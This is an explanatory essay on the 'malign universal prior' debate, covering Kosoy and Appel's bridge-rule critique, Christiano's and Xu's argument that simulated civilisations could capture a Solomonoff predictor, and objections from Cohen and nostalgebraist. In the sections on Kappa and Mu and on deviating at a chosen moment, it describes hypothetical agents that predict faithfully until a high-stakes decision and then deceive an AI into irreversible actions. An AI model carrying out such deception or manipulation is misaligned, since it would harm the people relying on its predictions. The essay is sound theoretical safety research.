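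A better argument concerns computation. Kosoy and Appel point out that when the true hypothesis is longer, an algorithm has to evaluate more candidates and evaluate them more often. The number of possible programs doubles with each extra bit, so a brute-force search for a program 100 bits longer has to cover about 2^100 times as many programs. An algorithm that builds its model in stages and checks each part against the data can avoid much of this search, but it needs a bridge whose parts it can check separately.

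They also argue that experience quickly eliminates hypotheses that predict badly but may separate the few good ones only slowly. Until the data separate them, the true hypothesis still carries the full penalty for its bridge rule, and even a rare mistake can be serious.

### The robot and the clump of dust

Kosoy and Appel also object on principle. People usually adopt a simplicity prior because they expect the world to follow simple laws. If most of the bits in the true hypothesis describe the agent's connection to the world, the prior mainly penalises the complexity of that connection rather than the complexity of the laws. In their example, a learner running on a robot, before it has any data, assigns about the same probability to being a random clump of dust in outer space as to being a robot, because an interface to the dust takes about as many bits to specify as an interface to the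 robot's computer.

Data settle this question quickly. Bits read from the dust are unrelated to the camera's data, so each has about an even chance of matching the next unpredictable bit. If there are 2^370 places where the learner might be, as in the coordinate count above, and one code for reading each of them, then about 400 unpredictable bits are enough to eliminate nearly all the wrong ones. This again measures the bits needed to locate the learner, but in data instead of program length, so the example adds nothing to the total.

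The example shows that the learner begins without information it could have had, namely that it is a running program and that a clump of dust doesn't run that program. Kosoy told Filan that under the ordinary hypothesis, it is "a completely random fact" that the agent is this machine and not the dust, and that the hypothesis must hard-code this fact. This matters if some rival hypothesis can account for the same fact in fewer bits, as simulators might try to arrange.

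### A towel on the camera

Suppose someone throws a towel over a robot's camera and every pixel turns black. The learner has a hypothesis that has worked well so far, but it also has a variant in which ordinary physics holds only until all the pixels are black. In Kosoy's example, the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of the electromagnetic force, then changes. This is absurd to a physicist because the laws of nature don't single out one camera. Kosoy argues that a Cartesian agent has to take the variant seriously because the exception adds very little to the length of the hypothesis.

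The exception adds few bits because the program already computes each frame in order to print it. It only needs an instruction that checks whether the frame is all zeros and another that describes what happens next. Nobody has counted the bits on a particular machine, but suppose that each instruction takes 15. The variant then starts at odds of about a billion to one against. The total probability the learner assigns to something strange happening is the sum over all possible consequences. That sum is at most about 2^(−15), or one in 33,000, since every variant must include the check. Without a bridge to refer to, the exception would have to pick out this camera in the language of physics. Specifying the location alone could take 370 bits, which would put the probability below 2^(−370).

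Whether one in 33,000 is too high is partly a matter of taste, and the figure depends on the machine. If the check took only five bits, the learner would assign something strange a probability of up to about 3 percent, which is hard to defend. Kosoy and Appel say that such an agent would have "high uncertainty" about the consequences of events that are simple from its own point of view. Its uncertainty is clearly high compared with a physicist's, but how high it is in absolute terms is unknown.

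Until the pixels go black, evidence cannot distinguish the hypothesis with the exception from the one without it, because both predict the same frames. One black frame followed by normal physics refutes the exception. A camera left overnight in an unlit room has probably already recorded such a frame. A single black frame does not rule out other exceptions, such as one that applies only after an hour of darkness or only when every pixel is white. Each of these remains possible until its condition has been met.

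A result in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) has the same structure. It concerns an agent that seeks reward but is penalised for departing from a second system, which has learned by Bayesian prediction to imitate people. Once a simple, unprecedented event occurs, the agent has an opportunity to switch to a simple reward-maximising policy, and training the imitator on more data doesn't remove the problem. However, the simplest unprecedented events do become more complicated with experience, as the paper illustrates by comparing the simplest one of the last month with the simplest one in the second month of life. A learner with a long history has already tested most of the short exceptions, so those that remain take more bits to specify and start with less weight.

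An agent that chooses its own actions may avoid the test altogether. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves an extreme case of this using what it calls a dogmatic prior. The construction takes any computable policy and adds to the prior an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy but gives zero reward forever after any deviation. If this environment has enough weight, AIXI follows the policy. It then never sees evidence against the threat, so its belief in the threat stays at its initial value. An exception under which covering the camera leads to permanent loss could survive in the same way.

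The theorem uses a prior designed to give the threatening environment a large weight, whereas the towel exception has only the weight that its length allows. If the permanent loss amounts to 1,000 units of reward and has a probability of one in 33,000, the expected loss is about 0.03 units, and the agent will cover the camera whenever it gains more than that by doing so. Exceptions of similar length that predict a large reward would offset part of this expected loss. An agent using Thompson sampling would usually cover the camera too, because it acts on one hypothesis at a time and would rarely draw the threatening one. The distortion is therefore most serious for an agent with very large future stakes that never explores.

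Kosoy and Appel note that the problem can return even if physics needs no bridge rule. Once an agent that cares about paperclips has a rule for finding them in its model of the world, adding a law that the fine-structure constant doubles when all the paperclips are red takes few extra bits.

### Theories of the agent's own origin

The theory of evolution explains why people exist, and most of us count this in its favour. We also use it to predict, for instance, that heavy use of antibiotics will produce resistant bacteria. Kosoy and Appel argue that a Cartesian agent cannot reason this way, because it takes its own existence as an axiom and so has nothing to explain. Kosoy told Filan that events before the agent existed are undefined in the Cartesian framework.

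Suppose two theories are equally long, but under the first a universe has a one in a thousand chance of ever producing a robot like this one, and under the second it is almost certain to. Someone who treats the robot's existence as evidence will favour the second theory by 1,000 to 1, or about ten bits. If Kosoy and Appel are right, a Cartesian learner running on the robot gets none of those ten bits.

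In most cases, though, the universal prior seems to supply them indirectly. A program that simulates a universe governed by chance can print the robot's data only in runs where the robot exists. In the other runs, the bridge finds no camera or reads something that doesn't match. The probability that the first theory assigns to the data therefore already includes the factor of one in a thousand. A deterministic version of that theory would be penalized equally for length, since it would need about ten more bits to specify the accident that led to the robot. Either way, the theory that makes the robot's existence unlikely loses weight, even though the learner does no reasoning about why it exists.

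The framework also allows a hypothesis to describe the past. Hutter's universe programs start at the Big Bang, and the observer program reads data only from the part of history that contains an observer. Such a learner can give more weight to evolution because it shortens the description of the plants, animals and bacteria that the camera records. The prediction about antibiotics comes from the same program.

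The learner does lose evidence about itself that never reaches its sensors. Suppose its source code is a million bits long and it has never read the code or seen a description of it. A theory that explains why someone would write exactly that program gains no weight for this, because the learner hasn't observed that the program is running. If the learner later reads its own code through the camera, the code becomes ordinary data and the theory that explains it gains weight in the usual way.

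## How simulators could capture the prior, step by step

A hypothesis that simulates our universe needs a bridge rule to find a particular camera in it. Another program could print the same data by simulating a different universe, whose inhabitants have worked out what the camera will record and written it somewhere easy to read. If that program is shorter, the universal prior gives it more weight, and the learner's predictions depend on what those inhabitants choose to write. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, made this argument in his 2016 essay "What does the universal prior actually look like?" He thought such programs probably make up the largest part of the prior whenever someone uses it for a meaningful decision. Mark Xu restated the argument with examples and rough numbers in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020).

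Xu starts with an invented version of the programming language Python in which the programmer must type every letter of code ten times. A program that prints "Hello, world!" then takes 67 characters. But the language also has Python's exec command, which runs ordinary Python supplied as quoted text, where the tenfold rule doesn't apply. Printing the same message with exec takes 66 characters. That saves only one character, but exec adds the same 44 characters to a program of any length, while each letter of code outside it takes ten. The shortest version of almost any longer program therefore uses exec, and it loses any security features that the invented language has and ordinary Python lacks.

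A simulated universe could provide a similar shortcut. To predict what a person will type, a program might simulate the person, the Earth or our whole universe. It might also simulate another universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours. The universal prior does not depend on running time, so the only penalty for this extra layer of simulation is the bits needed to describe it.

### The premises

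The argument has five premises:

1. Some very short programs simulate universes in which agents with goals evolve.
2. Some of these agents want to influence other universes.
3. They study their own laws of physics and work out where in their universe a short program would read its output.
4. They work out what data learners in other universes receive and write those data in these places, so the program that simulates them predicts correctly.
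5. They keep the predictions correct until a learner faces an important decision, then write whatever will steer it their way.

The argument works even if nobody runs the programs. A program's output is a mathematical fact, like a digit of pi. If a program simulates a civilisation that writes a 1 in the place the program reads, then its output is 1, and the universal prior gives that output the program's full weight. Christiano was thinking of systems that reason about the prior without computing it, so his simulators live in a universe that someone is only thinking about. He acknowledges that this raises the decision-theoretic question of whether agents in that position have any reason to act.

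For the first premise, Christiano guesses that Turing machines with only two to four internal states could produce universes hospitable to life. Xu estimates how many bytes are needed using Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton in which each cell lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. Programmers competing to write the shortest version have written it in 96, 39, 32 and 6 bytes, depending on the language, and Xu reports that the 6-byte version contains only about 4 bytes of information. He allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern in an eight-by-eight square and 2 bytes for a rule such as "read this cell every so many steps". He rounds the total to 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes.

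The starting pattern is the most doubtful part of this estimate. A pattern of ten cells can grow forever, but evolving intelligence is much harder, and nobody has shown that any of the 2^64 patterns in an eight-by-eight square would do it. Xu also uses the shortest code length, arguing that simulators can concentrate on learners whose machine describes their universe briefly. This is legitimate, but it limits which learners they can target.

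The second premise requires the simulators to have a motive. A civilisation that controls predictions in another universe can gain resources there that it could never reach physically. In Xu's example, someone uses the prior to decide which program to write and run next, and the simulators supply a program that brings the simulators themselves into existence in that person's world. Few civilisations need to have this motive. Christiano points out that if one in a thousand tries, this adds only about ten bits to the complexity of the hypothesis.

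Civilisations with opposite aims might cancel each other out, but Xu replies that one simple universe may outweigh all the others because weight falls exponentially with program length. Even a hundred equally influential civilisations could avoid a conflict if each acted with 1 percent probability, though each would lose about seven bits by doing so. Civilisations would have no motive to manipulate the prior if nobody used it for decisions, and Xu suggests that this might happen if they all recognise the danger.

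Xu illustrates the third premise with a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints a 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 otherwise. We could control its output by moving iron, but the program has to define iron, the Moon and the date, so it has little weight. In the Game of Life, a cell that was alive at the start takes far fewer bits to specify. Critics doubt that agents inside a program could identify its output channel or have the resources for the computation. The rest of the argument assumes that they can do both.

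### The anthropic update

Simulators gain influence only when a learner uses a universal prior for an important decision. In a step called the anthropic update, they condition on that fact when deciding which data to copy, so they don't need to predict every possible sequence.

The update reduces the number of bits needed to specify a location, which was about 370 in the earlier coordinate count. Suppose, for illustration, that a trillion learners in the same universe make predictions that matter. Simulators who have found all of them can number them, and an index into that list takes only 40 bits, about 330 fewer. The search requires an enormous amount of computation, but the simulators do it inside their own universe, so it doesn't lengthen the program.

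The true hypothesis doesn't have this saving. Its bridge rule has to pick out the camera from everything else a program could read, because the universal prior gives no extra weight to data that reach a learner. Cole Wyeth similarly argues in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) that Solomonoff induction has no bias towards hypotheses in which an agent computes the predictions, even though anything that makes predictions about our universe is part of that universe. Wyeth thinks this gives Christiano's argument some credence, but he still has many reservations.

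Simulators can also save bits by ignoring learners whose universal machine gives the simulators' universe a long description. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a suitable machine. By concentrating on those, the simulators can give each one a million to a billion times more weight, which saves 20 to 30 bits. He also supposes that one decision in a thousand is important, which saves another ten. These savings total 30 to 40 bits, too few to offset even Xu's 128-bit estimate for the simulators' universe. Most of the saving therefore has to come from not needing the bridge rule.

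Christiano gives a more general argument, which we can write as a formula. Let q(x) be the probability that a learner facing an important decision has received the data x, with more important decisions counting for more. Let c be the number of bits needed to specify simulators who copy data according to q, including their universe, their output channel and their willingness to try. They contribute 2^(−c) · q(x) to the prior. If the rest of the prior gives x a weight of r(x), the simulators' lead in bits is

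log₂(q(x)/r(x)) − c.

No distribution predicts better than q on average over the data that such learners receive. The average of the first term is therefore never negative, and it can only grow as more data arrive. It measures how many bits the rest of the prior loses by assigning probability to sequences that no important learner receives. The simulators lead on average if this loss exceeds c.

But this result is an average, and it may not hold for a particular learner. If the simulators consider a learner unimportant, q(x) is tiny for its data, and they may have no lead on that data. The formula also assumes that they can work out q, which would require them to survey all the universes in which anyone uses the prior. A sceptical reader of Wyeth's essay guessed that the argument will fail at a point like one of these when someone tries to formalise it.

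A program could also make the anthropic update directly, without any simulators. It would search through possible universes for learners making important decisions and print their data. It would have the same advantage over the true hypothesis but contain no agents trying to mislead the learner. If it were much shorter than the simulators' program, the prior would be safe from them. Christiano thinks it would be longer, because it must describe the universal prior, and doing that in the prior's own language takes many more bits than describing a simple universe where agents can discover the prior themselves. This is plausible but hard to check, since nobody has written either program.

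Xu also estimates that the observations behind an important decision contain at least a megabyte of information, so any program that reproduces them must be at least a million bytes long. The simulators' universe takes up at most 1,000 of those bytes, he argues, which leaves plenty of room to specify simulators who care about this decision. But if the data contain that much incompressible information, the true hypothesis must include it too. The megabyte then adds the same length to both hypotheses, so the comparison still depends on the bits that only one of them needs.

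### Kappa and Mu

Kosoy and Appel's version, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, centres on the bridge rule. They imagine a superintelligent Cartesian AI called Kappa that people have deployed in our universe, and another superintelligence called Mu in a purely hypothetical one. Mu wants to affect our universe, so it simulates Kappa's surroundings. Kappa can't tell in advance whether it is in our universe or in one of the simulations, so it has to consider both possibilities.

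Mu then sets up the simulation so that its bridge rule is as simple as possible. Machines in Mu's universe can compute the finished pixels and store them as plain ones and zeros in a place that is easy to describe, so the hypothesis that Kappa is in Mu's simulation needs only a short rule for reading them. Mu's machines still carry out all the computation in the long bridge rule, but the program doesn't have to include their instructions, because those result from the laws and history of Mu's universe.

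If this saves enough bits, Kappa becomes almost certain that it is in a simulation. Mu keeps the simulation identical to our world until a moment it chooses, then makes it diverge so that Kappa takes an irreversible action in Mu's favour. Kosoy and Appel call this an acausal attack, because no signal passes between the two universes. It works only if Kappa can predict Mu's motives in some detail, which would require "metacosmology", the study of what kinds of universes have simple laws and what the minds in them tend to want.

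Christiano's version uses an ideal predictor that weighs every program, but Kappa doesn't have to compute Mu's universe if it can reason about what an agent like Mu would do. The attack could therefore apply to a powerful AI that only approximates the universal prior, provided it favours simple explanations and treats its own data as the thing to explain. This makes the argument more relevant to machines people could build. It also makes the argument harder to state exactly, because no theorem describes how such an AI would weigh hypotheses it can't compute.

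Kosoy and Appel extend the argument to the rule an agent uses to find what it values, such as paperclips, in its model of the world. Mu could write a record of the paperclips in an easily described part of its own universe, where a very short rule would find them. Giving an agent goals about the physical world therefore doesn't protect it from the attack if it still needs a long rule to find what it values.

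### A worked comparison

The example below compares the true hypothesis with a malign one, meaning one that predicts well until a chosen moment because the agents inside it want to influence whoever uses the prediction. The numbers are invented and far smaller than Hutter's estimates for real physics.

| | True hypothesis | Malign, cheap selection | Malign, costly selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics of the simulated universe | 200 bits | 150 bits | 150 bits |
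| Bridge rule or output channel | 400 bits | 50 bits | 50 bits |
| Selecting this target | none | 300 bits | 450 bits |
| Total | 600 bits | 500 bits | 650 bits |

If selection takes few bits to specify, the malign hypothesis is 100 bits shorter than the true one, so the prior favours it by 2^100 to 1, or about 10^30 to 1. If selection takes many bits, the malign hypothesis is 50 bits longer, and the prior favours the true one by about 10^15 to 1.

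The simulators capture the prior if they save more bits than it takes to specify that they copy this learner's data and not someone else's. They save 50 bits on physics and 350 by replacing the bridge rule with an output channel, so this specification must take fewer than 400 bits.

To select a learner in our universe, the simulators must also select our universe. If they weigh universes by length, as the prior does, this takes about 200 bits, the same as the physics in the true hypothesis, so the two cancel. If picking out the learner within our universe takes another 100 bits, then the simulators' universe, their output channel and the learner's index take 300 bits in total, compared with 400 for the bridge rule. If the index takes 250 bits, the total is 450, which is more than the bridge rule. The anthropic update matters because it shortens this index. It could also reduce the bits needed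 to select our universe by excluding universes without any important learners.

A lead of 100 bits falls only to about 83 bits if one civilisation in a thousand tries to influence the prior and, to avoid conflict with others, acts with a probability of 1 percent. The choice of universal machine matters more, since a shift of up to 200 bits, as in the earlier example of two machines, could reverse either result in the table.

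There may also be many malign hypotheses, and a learner is safe only if the true hypothesis outweighs all of them combined. A thousand malign hypotheses of 650 bits each would together weigh about as much as one of 640 bits, still far less than the true hypothesis.

Real bridge rules could produce much larger differences. Kosoy and Appel mention an allowance of 500 bits, which corresponds to a factor of 2^500, or about 10^150. If a bridge rule for a camera takes thousands of bits, as their view of its complexity suggests, the simulators could have an advantage despite a very large selection penalty. But if a clever rule for reading memory cells takes only a few hundred bits, they might have no advantage.

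### Deviating at a chosen moment

Adding an exception to a program, such as the earlier one about a towel over the camera, makes the program longer. One could therefore object that a program that predicts the first N bits correctly and then deviates must be longer than one that keeps predicting correctly. Xu replies that the malign program contains no such exception. It describes the laws and starting conditions of a universe, and the agents who evolve there decide to deviate because it serves their goals. The program already computes their decision, so they can choose a later moment or a more elaborate plan without making the program longer.

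Christiano expects that some civilisations would choose to keep producing accurate predictions rather than manipulate them. If these civilisations hold half of the simulators' weight, the manipulators lose only one bit. The manipulators' rarity would cancel a 100-bit lead only if they held less than one part in 10^30 of the simulators' weight.

Until the deviation, the data don't change the odds between the malign hypothesis and the true one. Afterwards, the malign hypothesis can lose its weight immediately. Suppose it leads by 100 bits and predicts a 0 with certainty, but a 1 follows. The learner gave the 1 a probability of about 2^(−100), so it incurs a loss of about 100 bits and then discards the malign hypothesis. The general theorem guarantees only that the total loss will be at most 600 bits, the length of the true hypothesis, so it doesn't rule out a disastrous prediction like this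 one.

If a false prediction persuades someone to run a program that takes control of their computers, correcting the learner's beliefs afterwards doesn't undo the damage. The simulators lose their credibility with this learner, but that may not matter to them because they may only need to deceive it once.

More training data would remove simulators who deviate early or copy the data badly, but not those who can tell training from an important decision and are willing to wait. Christiano concedes that the problem would not be important if people got feedback on every important decision and had time to recover from mistakes. The argument therefore requires at least one decision that the simulators can recognise and that people can neither test in advance nor reverse.

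### Predictors and planners

A pure predictor forecasts data that arrive regardless of what it predicts, such as tomorrow's light readings from a telescope. If simulators give a false reading, the next observation refutes them. The error bounds apply in full, and the false prediction does harm only if someone acts on it before the observation arrives.

This changes when people's actions affect the data. Suppose a company asks a predictor which of two programs the company will be running next year, then installs whichever one the predictor names. The simulators name the program they want and the company installs it. The prediction comes true, so the malign hypothesis keeps its weight. The theorem doesn't exclude this, because it assumes that some program could generate the data. That assumption can fail if the company follows an ideal universal predictor, since the data then depend on something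 uncomputable.

A planner such as AIXI predicts the results of several actions and then takes only one, so most of its predictions are never tested. Suppose that its total reward must lie between 0 and 1, and that action A would give 0.9 and action B would give 0.2. The malign hypothesis correctly predicts 0.2 for B but wrongly predicts 0 for A. If it dominates the planner's beliefs, the planner chooses B and receives 0.2. The correct hypothesis also predicted 0.2 for B, so the odds between the two hypotheses stay the same, and the planner will make the same mistake the next time it faces this choice.

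The dogmatic prior described earlier works the same way, except that its designer has to give the threatening environment a large weight. Simulators could obtain that weight through a short program and choose which actions to make look dangerous. They wouldn't lose credibility, because the planner never takes the action that would expose them.

A planner could escape by trying A once, but an agent that maximises expected reward has no reason to do so when almost certain that A gives nothing. Forced exploration is also risky if trying A would be irreversible. The true hypothesis may instead outweigh the malign one, as in costly selection, where the malign hypothesis has about 2^(−50) times the weight of the true one. If total reward is between 0 and 1, the malign hypothesis can then change an action's expected value by at most about 10^(−15). If rewards are unbounded, a threatened loss of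 2^50 units at that probability would count as much as a certain loss of one unit.

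## Whether the simulators could find the output channel and afford the computation

In the worked comparison, the malign hypothesis uses 50 bits for its output channel. This assumes that the simulators write their predictions where the program reads them, but they cannot observe where that is. Michael Cohen raised this objection in *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* (2021), and Christiano answered him at length in the comments.

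### The write-only tape

Cohen treats the universal prior as a mixture of Turing machines that gives less weight to machines with more internal states. Each machine takes random bits from an input tape, calculates on work tapes and writes its predictions on an output tape. The simulators are patterns on the work tapes. The machine never reads the output tape, so the output doesn't affect the work tapes, and the simulators can't observe the output or anything that depends on it. They could know the complete physics of their universe without knowing what the machine writes on the output tape.

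Each machine that writes a 1 at some point in the calculation has an equally likely counterpart that contains the same universe but writes a 0 there. Cohen concludes that a conspicuous place, such as the only cell alive at the start of a cellular automaton, is no more likely than any other to affect the output.

His example is a machine with ten states, an input tape, two work tapes and a binary alphabet. Its three reading heads can see eight combinations of symbols, so with ten states there are 80 possible situations. In each one the machine can output a 0, a 1 or nothing, so there are 3^80 possible sets of output instructions, or about 10^38. If these are all equally likely, any guess has a probability of about 2^(−127) of being right, however intelligent the simulators are. In general, agents who act on a guess about something they can't observe lose, on average, at least as many bits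 as the entropy of that thing.

If we replace the 50 bits in the worked comparison with 127, the malign hypothesis in which selection takes few bits grows from 500 bits to 577. It is still 23 bits shorter than the true hypothesis, but we would need an estimate for the true bridge rule to know which is actually shorter.

Christiano accepts that the simulators have to guess, but argues that the true hypothesis faces the same odds. It needs output instructions too, and the people who built the camera knew nothing about the machine and weren't trying to make the camera easy for it to read. He says that none of the 3^80 sets of instructions would print a camera's data. If physics were the Game of Life, the recording would be a pattern of magnetisation on a moving hard drive, spread over a vast number of cells, and the machine would need many extra states to find and decode it. In Cohen's machine,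 each extra state creates eight more situations, which adds 13 bits per state for the output instructions alone.

The simulators can rearrange their universe so that simple output rules print the message they want. Christiano suggests they could store the message in one cell over consecutive time steps, copy it to a huge number of places, write it near the point where the universe began, or encode it in the most energetic events they can produce. They can do all of these at once, so that many rules print the same message. Covering 1,000 equally likely rules saves about ten bits compared with covering one. Most rules print something nobody could control, but those rules don't reproduce the camera's data either, so they don't affect the comparison.

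He thinks the camera has two small advantages. It exists earlier in history, and its world contains fewer interesting things, so a rule such as "find an interesting structure and read from it" would find the camera more easily. He wrote that the simulators win "by a huge margin and with very little uncertainty", but elsewhere in the thread he called this conclusion tentative and said new considerations could overturn it. He also challenged Cohen to describe a rule for printing the camera's data that was simpler than every rule the simulators could control. Cohen didn't offer one, but nobody has counted the output rules for a universe complex enough to contain a camera, so the size of the margin is a matter of judgement.

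Cohen also asked what the simulators could do if they wanted only to make the next output bit a 1. By symmetry, every action leaves the probability at one half. Christiano agreed about an isolated bit but pointed out that the simulators write a long sequence, most of which the learner can check. Suppose the data so far are 0110 and the simulators want the learner to expect a 1. They write 01101, using photons of one frequency for 1 and another for 0. A machine that uses the same code prints 01101. A machine that uses the opposite code prints 10010, which contradicts the data at the first bit. The simulators lose half their weight when the machines with the opposite code are eliminated, but the machines that survive all predict a 1. The true hypothesis also loses half its weight, because it too has to specify which physical state counts as a 1.

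This answers the symmetry argument. Cohen later conceded that the simulators aren't completely ignorant, because writing a particular 1,000-bit string somewhere in their universe makes it more likely to appear in the output. He still thought their control would be extremely imprecise.

### Reasons to act, and acting at random

Cohen also doubted that the simulators would want to influence the output. If they believe they exist only because someone is running their machine to predict data, they should infer that its output has matched the data so far. Their safest policy is then to change nothing, since a false prediction would end the simulation. He also thought the output would probably depend on complicated features of their world, because a much shorter program could have printed anything simple. Influencing it might then require them to reorganise their civilisation, which most of them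 would oppose.

Christiano replied that nobody is running these machines, so there is no simulation to end. He also has in mind output channels that haven't started printing yet, just as a program that reads a camera prints nothing until the camera exists. Those channels have no record of correct predictions to protect.

Simulators can't physically affect a person who is only reasoning about them, so they have a reason to act only if they count the correlation between their choice and that person's conclusion as influence. If few civilisations reason this way, the malign hypothesis becomes less probable, and if none do, Christiano accepts that the argument fails. He describes one case that doesn't depend on this reasoning, in which the person might simulate the early history of some civilisations to see whether they commit to manipulating the prior. A commitment made inside such a simulation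 would causally affect the person's beliefs.

Readers of Cole Wyeth's 2025 post, *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, disagreed about whether a better decision theory would protect the learner. One suggested that an agent could refuse to do what simulators want, which would leave them no reason to simulate it. Another replied that the agent must first have beliefs about its situation, and these come from the prior. The agent's model of the world may predict that most of the available actions will end badly, without the agent ever recognising this as a demand it could refuse.

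Cohen also rejected Christiano's argument that a civilisation could reduce the resources it expected to use by attempting manipulation with a probability of only 1 percent, which would lower its weight by about seven bits. Cohen objected that goal-directed agents don't behave like this. If a pair of shoes isn't worth $100, a 1 percent chance of paying $100 for them isn't worth taking either, because the expected benefit falls in proportion to the expected cost. He thought Christiano was replacing rational choice with random choice whenever rational choice led to the wrong answer.

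Christiano replied that the benefit doesn't fall in proportion. Suppose the simulators' hypotheses outweigh the true one by 1,000 to 1, which gives them 99.9 percent of the learner's belief. If the simulators act with probability one half, the odds fall to 500 to 1, but their share falls only to 99.8 percent. If they act with probability 1 percent, the odds fall to 10 to 1, and their share is still about 91 percent. The arithmetic is correct, and it shows why simulators with a large lead might randomise. The argument depends on the learner being able to predict the simulators' policy, and on the simulators starting with a lead of well over seven bits.

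### A competitor without agents

Even simulators who can find a channel have to outweigh the agent-free program that makes the anthropic update directly. Christiano expects that program to be longer because it has to describe the prior in the prior's own language. He says even simple interpreters of this kind are far longer than the simplest universes.

Cohen thinks the simulators' universe has the same overhead. An advanced civilisation can exist only where physics supports general computation, so he expects universes that organise themselves into a simple computation to be at least as common as universes that organise themselves into life. He also considers the anthropic update a simple computation, since Christiano could describe it briefly. A brief description is weak evidence of a short program, because a short English phrase like "important decision" could take many bits to define.

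Cohen eventually gave rough estimates. The ranges are his 50 percent intervals for the estimates he would reach after an hour's thought.

| Requirement | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with goals emerge | 18 bits | 10–50 |
| The machine hasn't printed anything yet | 18 bits | 10–30 |
| They guess correctly how to control the output | 40 bits | 18–150 |
| They decide to copy data that matter to decisions | 15 bits | 8–35 |
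| They decide to deceive the learner later | 5 bits | 1–12 |
| **Program that makes the update without agents** | **30 bits** | **18–100** |

The simulators' requirements add up to 96 bits, so the program without agents is favored by 66 bits, or about 7 × 10^19 to 1. The ranges are wide enough to reverse the comparison.

Christiano objected to the first three rows, arguing that a program that searches possible worlds for important predictors could instead search for something easier to define, such as the sequence that appears most often or the most energetic events. The simulators could then make sure that this search found their message. He thinks any search for important predictors has an obviously simpler counterpart that the simulators could exploit. He also argued that the fourth row mostly disappears if the program searches for a pattern that civilisations usually produce on purpose,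 since finding the pattern already selects the civilisations that tried. He found the 20 bits in the last two rows surprisingly high, though not indefensible, since they imply that only one civilisation in a million would both copy the data and then deceive the learner.

Cohen agreed that searching for such a pattern would save a significant number of bits. His first impression was that the two searches differ in length by no more than 8 to 15 bits. Suppose the search for the simulators' message takes 15 bits and the search for important predictors takes 30. With the 20 bits from the last two rows, the simulators need 35 and lose by five. Without the fourth row, they need only 20 and win by ten. Changing the universal machine could easily shift the result by more than ten bits.

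The two men agreed that the simulators control nearly every important prediction if their program has clearly more weight, and very few if it has clearly less. They didn't agree on which is the case, and neither had derived the relevant lengths.

### Simulating a predictor that also runs the simulators

The argument also assumes that the simulators can study the people they want to influence. In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist asked how a computable civilisation could do this when the universal prior is uncomputable. If someone in another universe has access to the exact prior, no program can simulate that universe. If people there use a computable approximation, the simulators can study them but may be unable to influence them. The simulators' program has a large weight in the exact prior because it is short. But a practical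 approximation would probably favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a whole universe before it prints anything is very slow.

The simulators would also be simulating themselves. Their machine runs their universe, where they simulate a second universe containing a predictor. That predictor runs many programs, including the simulators' own machine. Each level also involves computing irrelevant galaxies and other programs, so the inner copy runs more slowly than the original. Suppose each step of the copy takes 1,000 steps of the original and the civilisation arises at step 10^15. The original has to reach step 10^18 before the copy reaches the civilisation's beginning. The simulators therefore see the predictor read their output only long after they produced it, when they can no longer change it.

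nostalgebraist saw a partial way out, which is to infer what the predictor will do without simulating every step. This might work for finding the output channel, because a channel that someone has used once is likely to be used again. It is harder for choosing the message, since the simulators would have to forecast events in the other universe very far ahead to know which prediction served them. The argument therefore needs a gap between the power required to run the prior and the power required to understand it well enough to steer it.

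Several people replied that such gaps are common. One gave the example of an expert on a panel of ten advising a government, who can guess how officials decide whom to trust and exploit this without building a copy of the government. Another commenter objected that the other nine experts can do the same, so an expert can steer the outcome only by being better at it than the others. A third suggested that simulators could reason about which kinds of universe are common and what their inhabitants tend to do, without any detailed simulation. This would avoid the delay, but nobody has shown how accurate such reasoning could be.

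Uncomputability seems easier to remove than the shortage of computing power. A commenter on Wyeth's post proposed a finite version of Solomonoff induction that gives equal weight to all programs of N bits and runs each for at most T steps. The predictor's total loss exceeds that of any program in the set by at most about that program's description length, as in the ideal case. It is computable, but it needs about 2^N × T steps, while a civilisation inside one of its programs has at most T. If N is 100, the predictor does about 10^30 times as much computation as the civilisation trying to understand it. The simulators would need a very efficient shortcut, so the finite version keeps the main difficulty nostalgebraist described.

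The same commenter thought the finite predictor would behave sensibly because its errors are bounded. Another replied that this bound, like the original one, doesn't limit when the errors occur.

### Approximations inside approximations

A defender of the argument replied to nostalgebraist that theorists often study an ideal case and correct for the differences later, so we could assume that the simulators approximate the prior well and leave the details aside. nostalgebraist answered that small errors sometimes change a result completely. For example, a theory that leaves out the thin layer of slow air around an aircraft wing gets the forces on the wing wrong.

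In the ideal case, the prior inside the simulators' universe is the same prior that contains them, so there is only one object to analyse. If the simulators use an approximation, the programs inside it may contain a coarser approximation, and so on. The result depends on whether this series converges, and nostalgebraist admitted having no idea whether it does.

The defender pointed to chess programs, which also face a regress when they reason about an opponent who is reasoning about them. Some play well even when they model the deeper levels as random moves. The defender also cited reflective oracles, which earlier work had used to let AIXI reason about opponents as powerful as itself. They allow a consistent model in which predictors and simulators reason about each other exactly.

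Another commenter thought that consistency might leave the simulators with nothing useful to write. If they ask an oracle which bit they will write and then write the opposite, the only consistent answer is a probability of one half for each bit, so their message is noise. If they write whatever the oracle predicts, then 0 and 1 are both consistent answers, and the theory doesn't determine which one the oracle gives. The defender replied that many situations are less extreme. If only two of 2^100 possible actions are consistent, learning this narrows the possibilities by 99 bits. The other commenter asked for a proper mathematical model, which nobody in the discussion supplied.

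nostalgebraist raised a further problem for versions in which everyone lives inside some program and uses the prior to work out which one. The potential manipulators are then potential victims as well. If they expect others to reason as they do, choosing to manipulate amounts to choosing to be manipulated, so they might all refrain. A commenter agreed that this could happen but thought some powerful agents might be naive enough to remain targets. On this version of the argument the two largely agreed, and nostalgebraist called it something they basically understood, unlike the standard presentations.

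David Matolcsi has since argued in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that Solomonoff induction is "not particularly load-bearing" in Christiano's case and that a more general argument can replace it. If so, showing that simulators can't compute the exact prior would defeat one version of the argument but would not address the general concern.

### Wyeth's change of position

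Wyeth used to reject the argument because he thought the universal prior's inferences were correct. He thought that if the prior assigned significant probability to interfering simulators, then we should too, and there was no attack. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, he credits his change of mind to conversations at an agent foundations conference, particularly one with Sam Eisenstat. He now thinks the argument has no obvious logical flaw.

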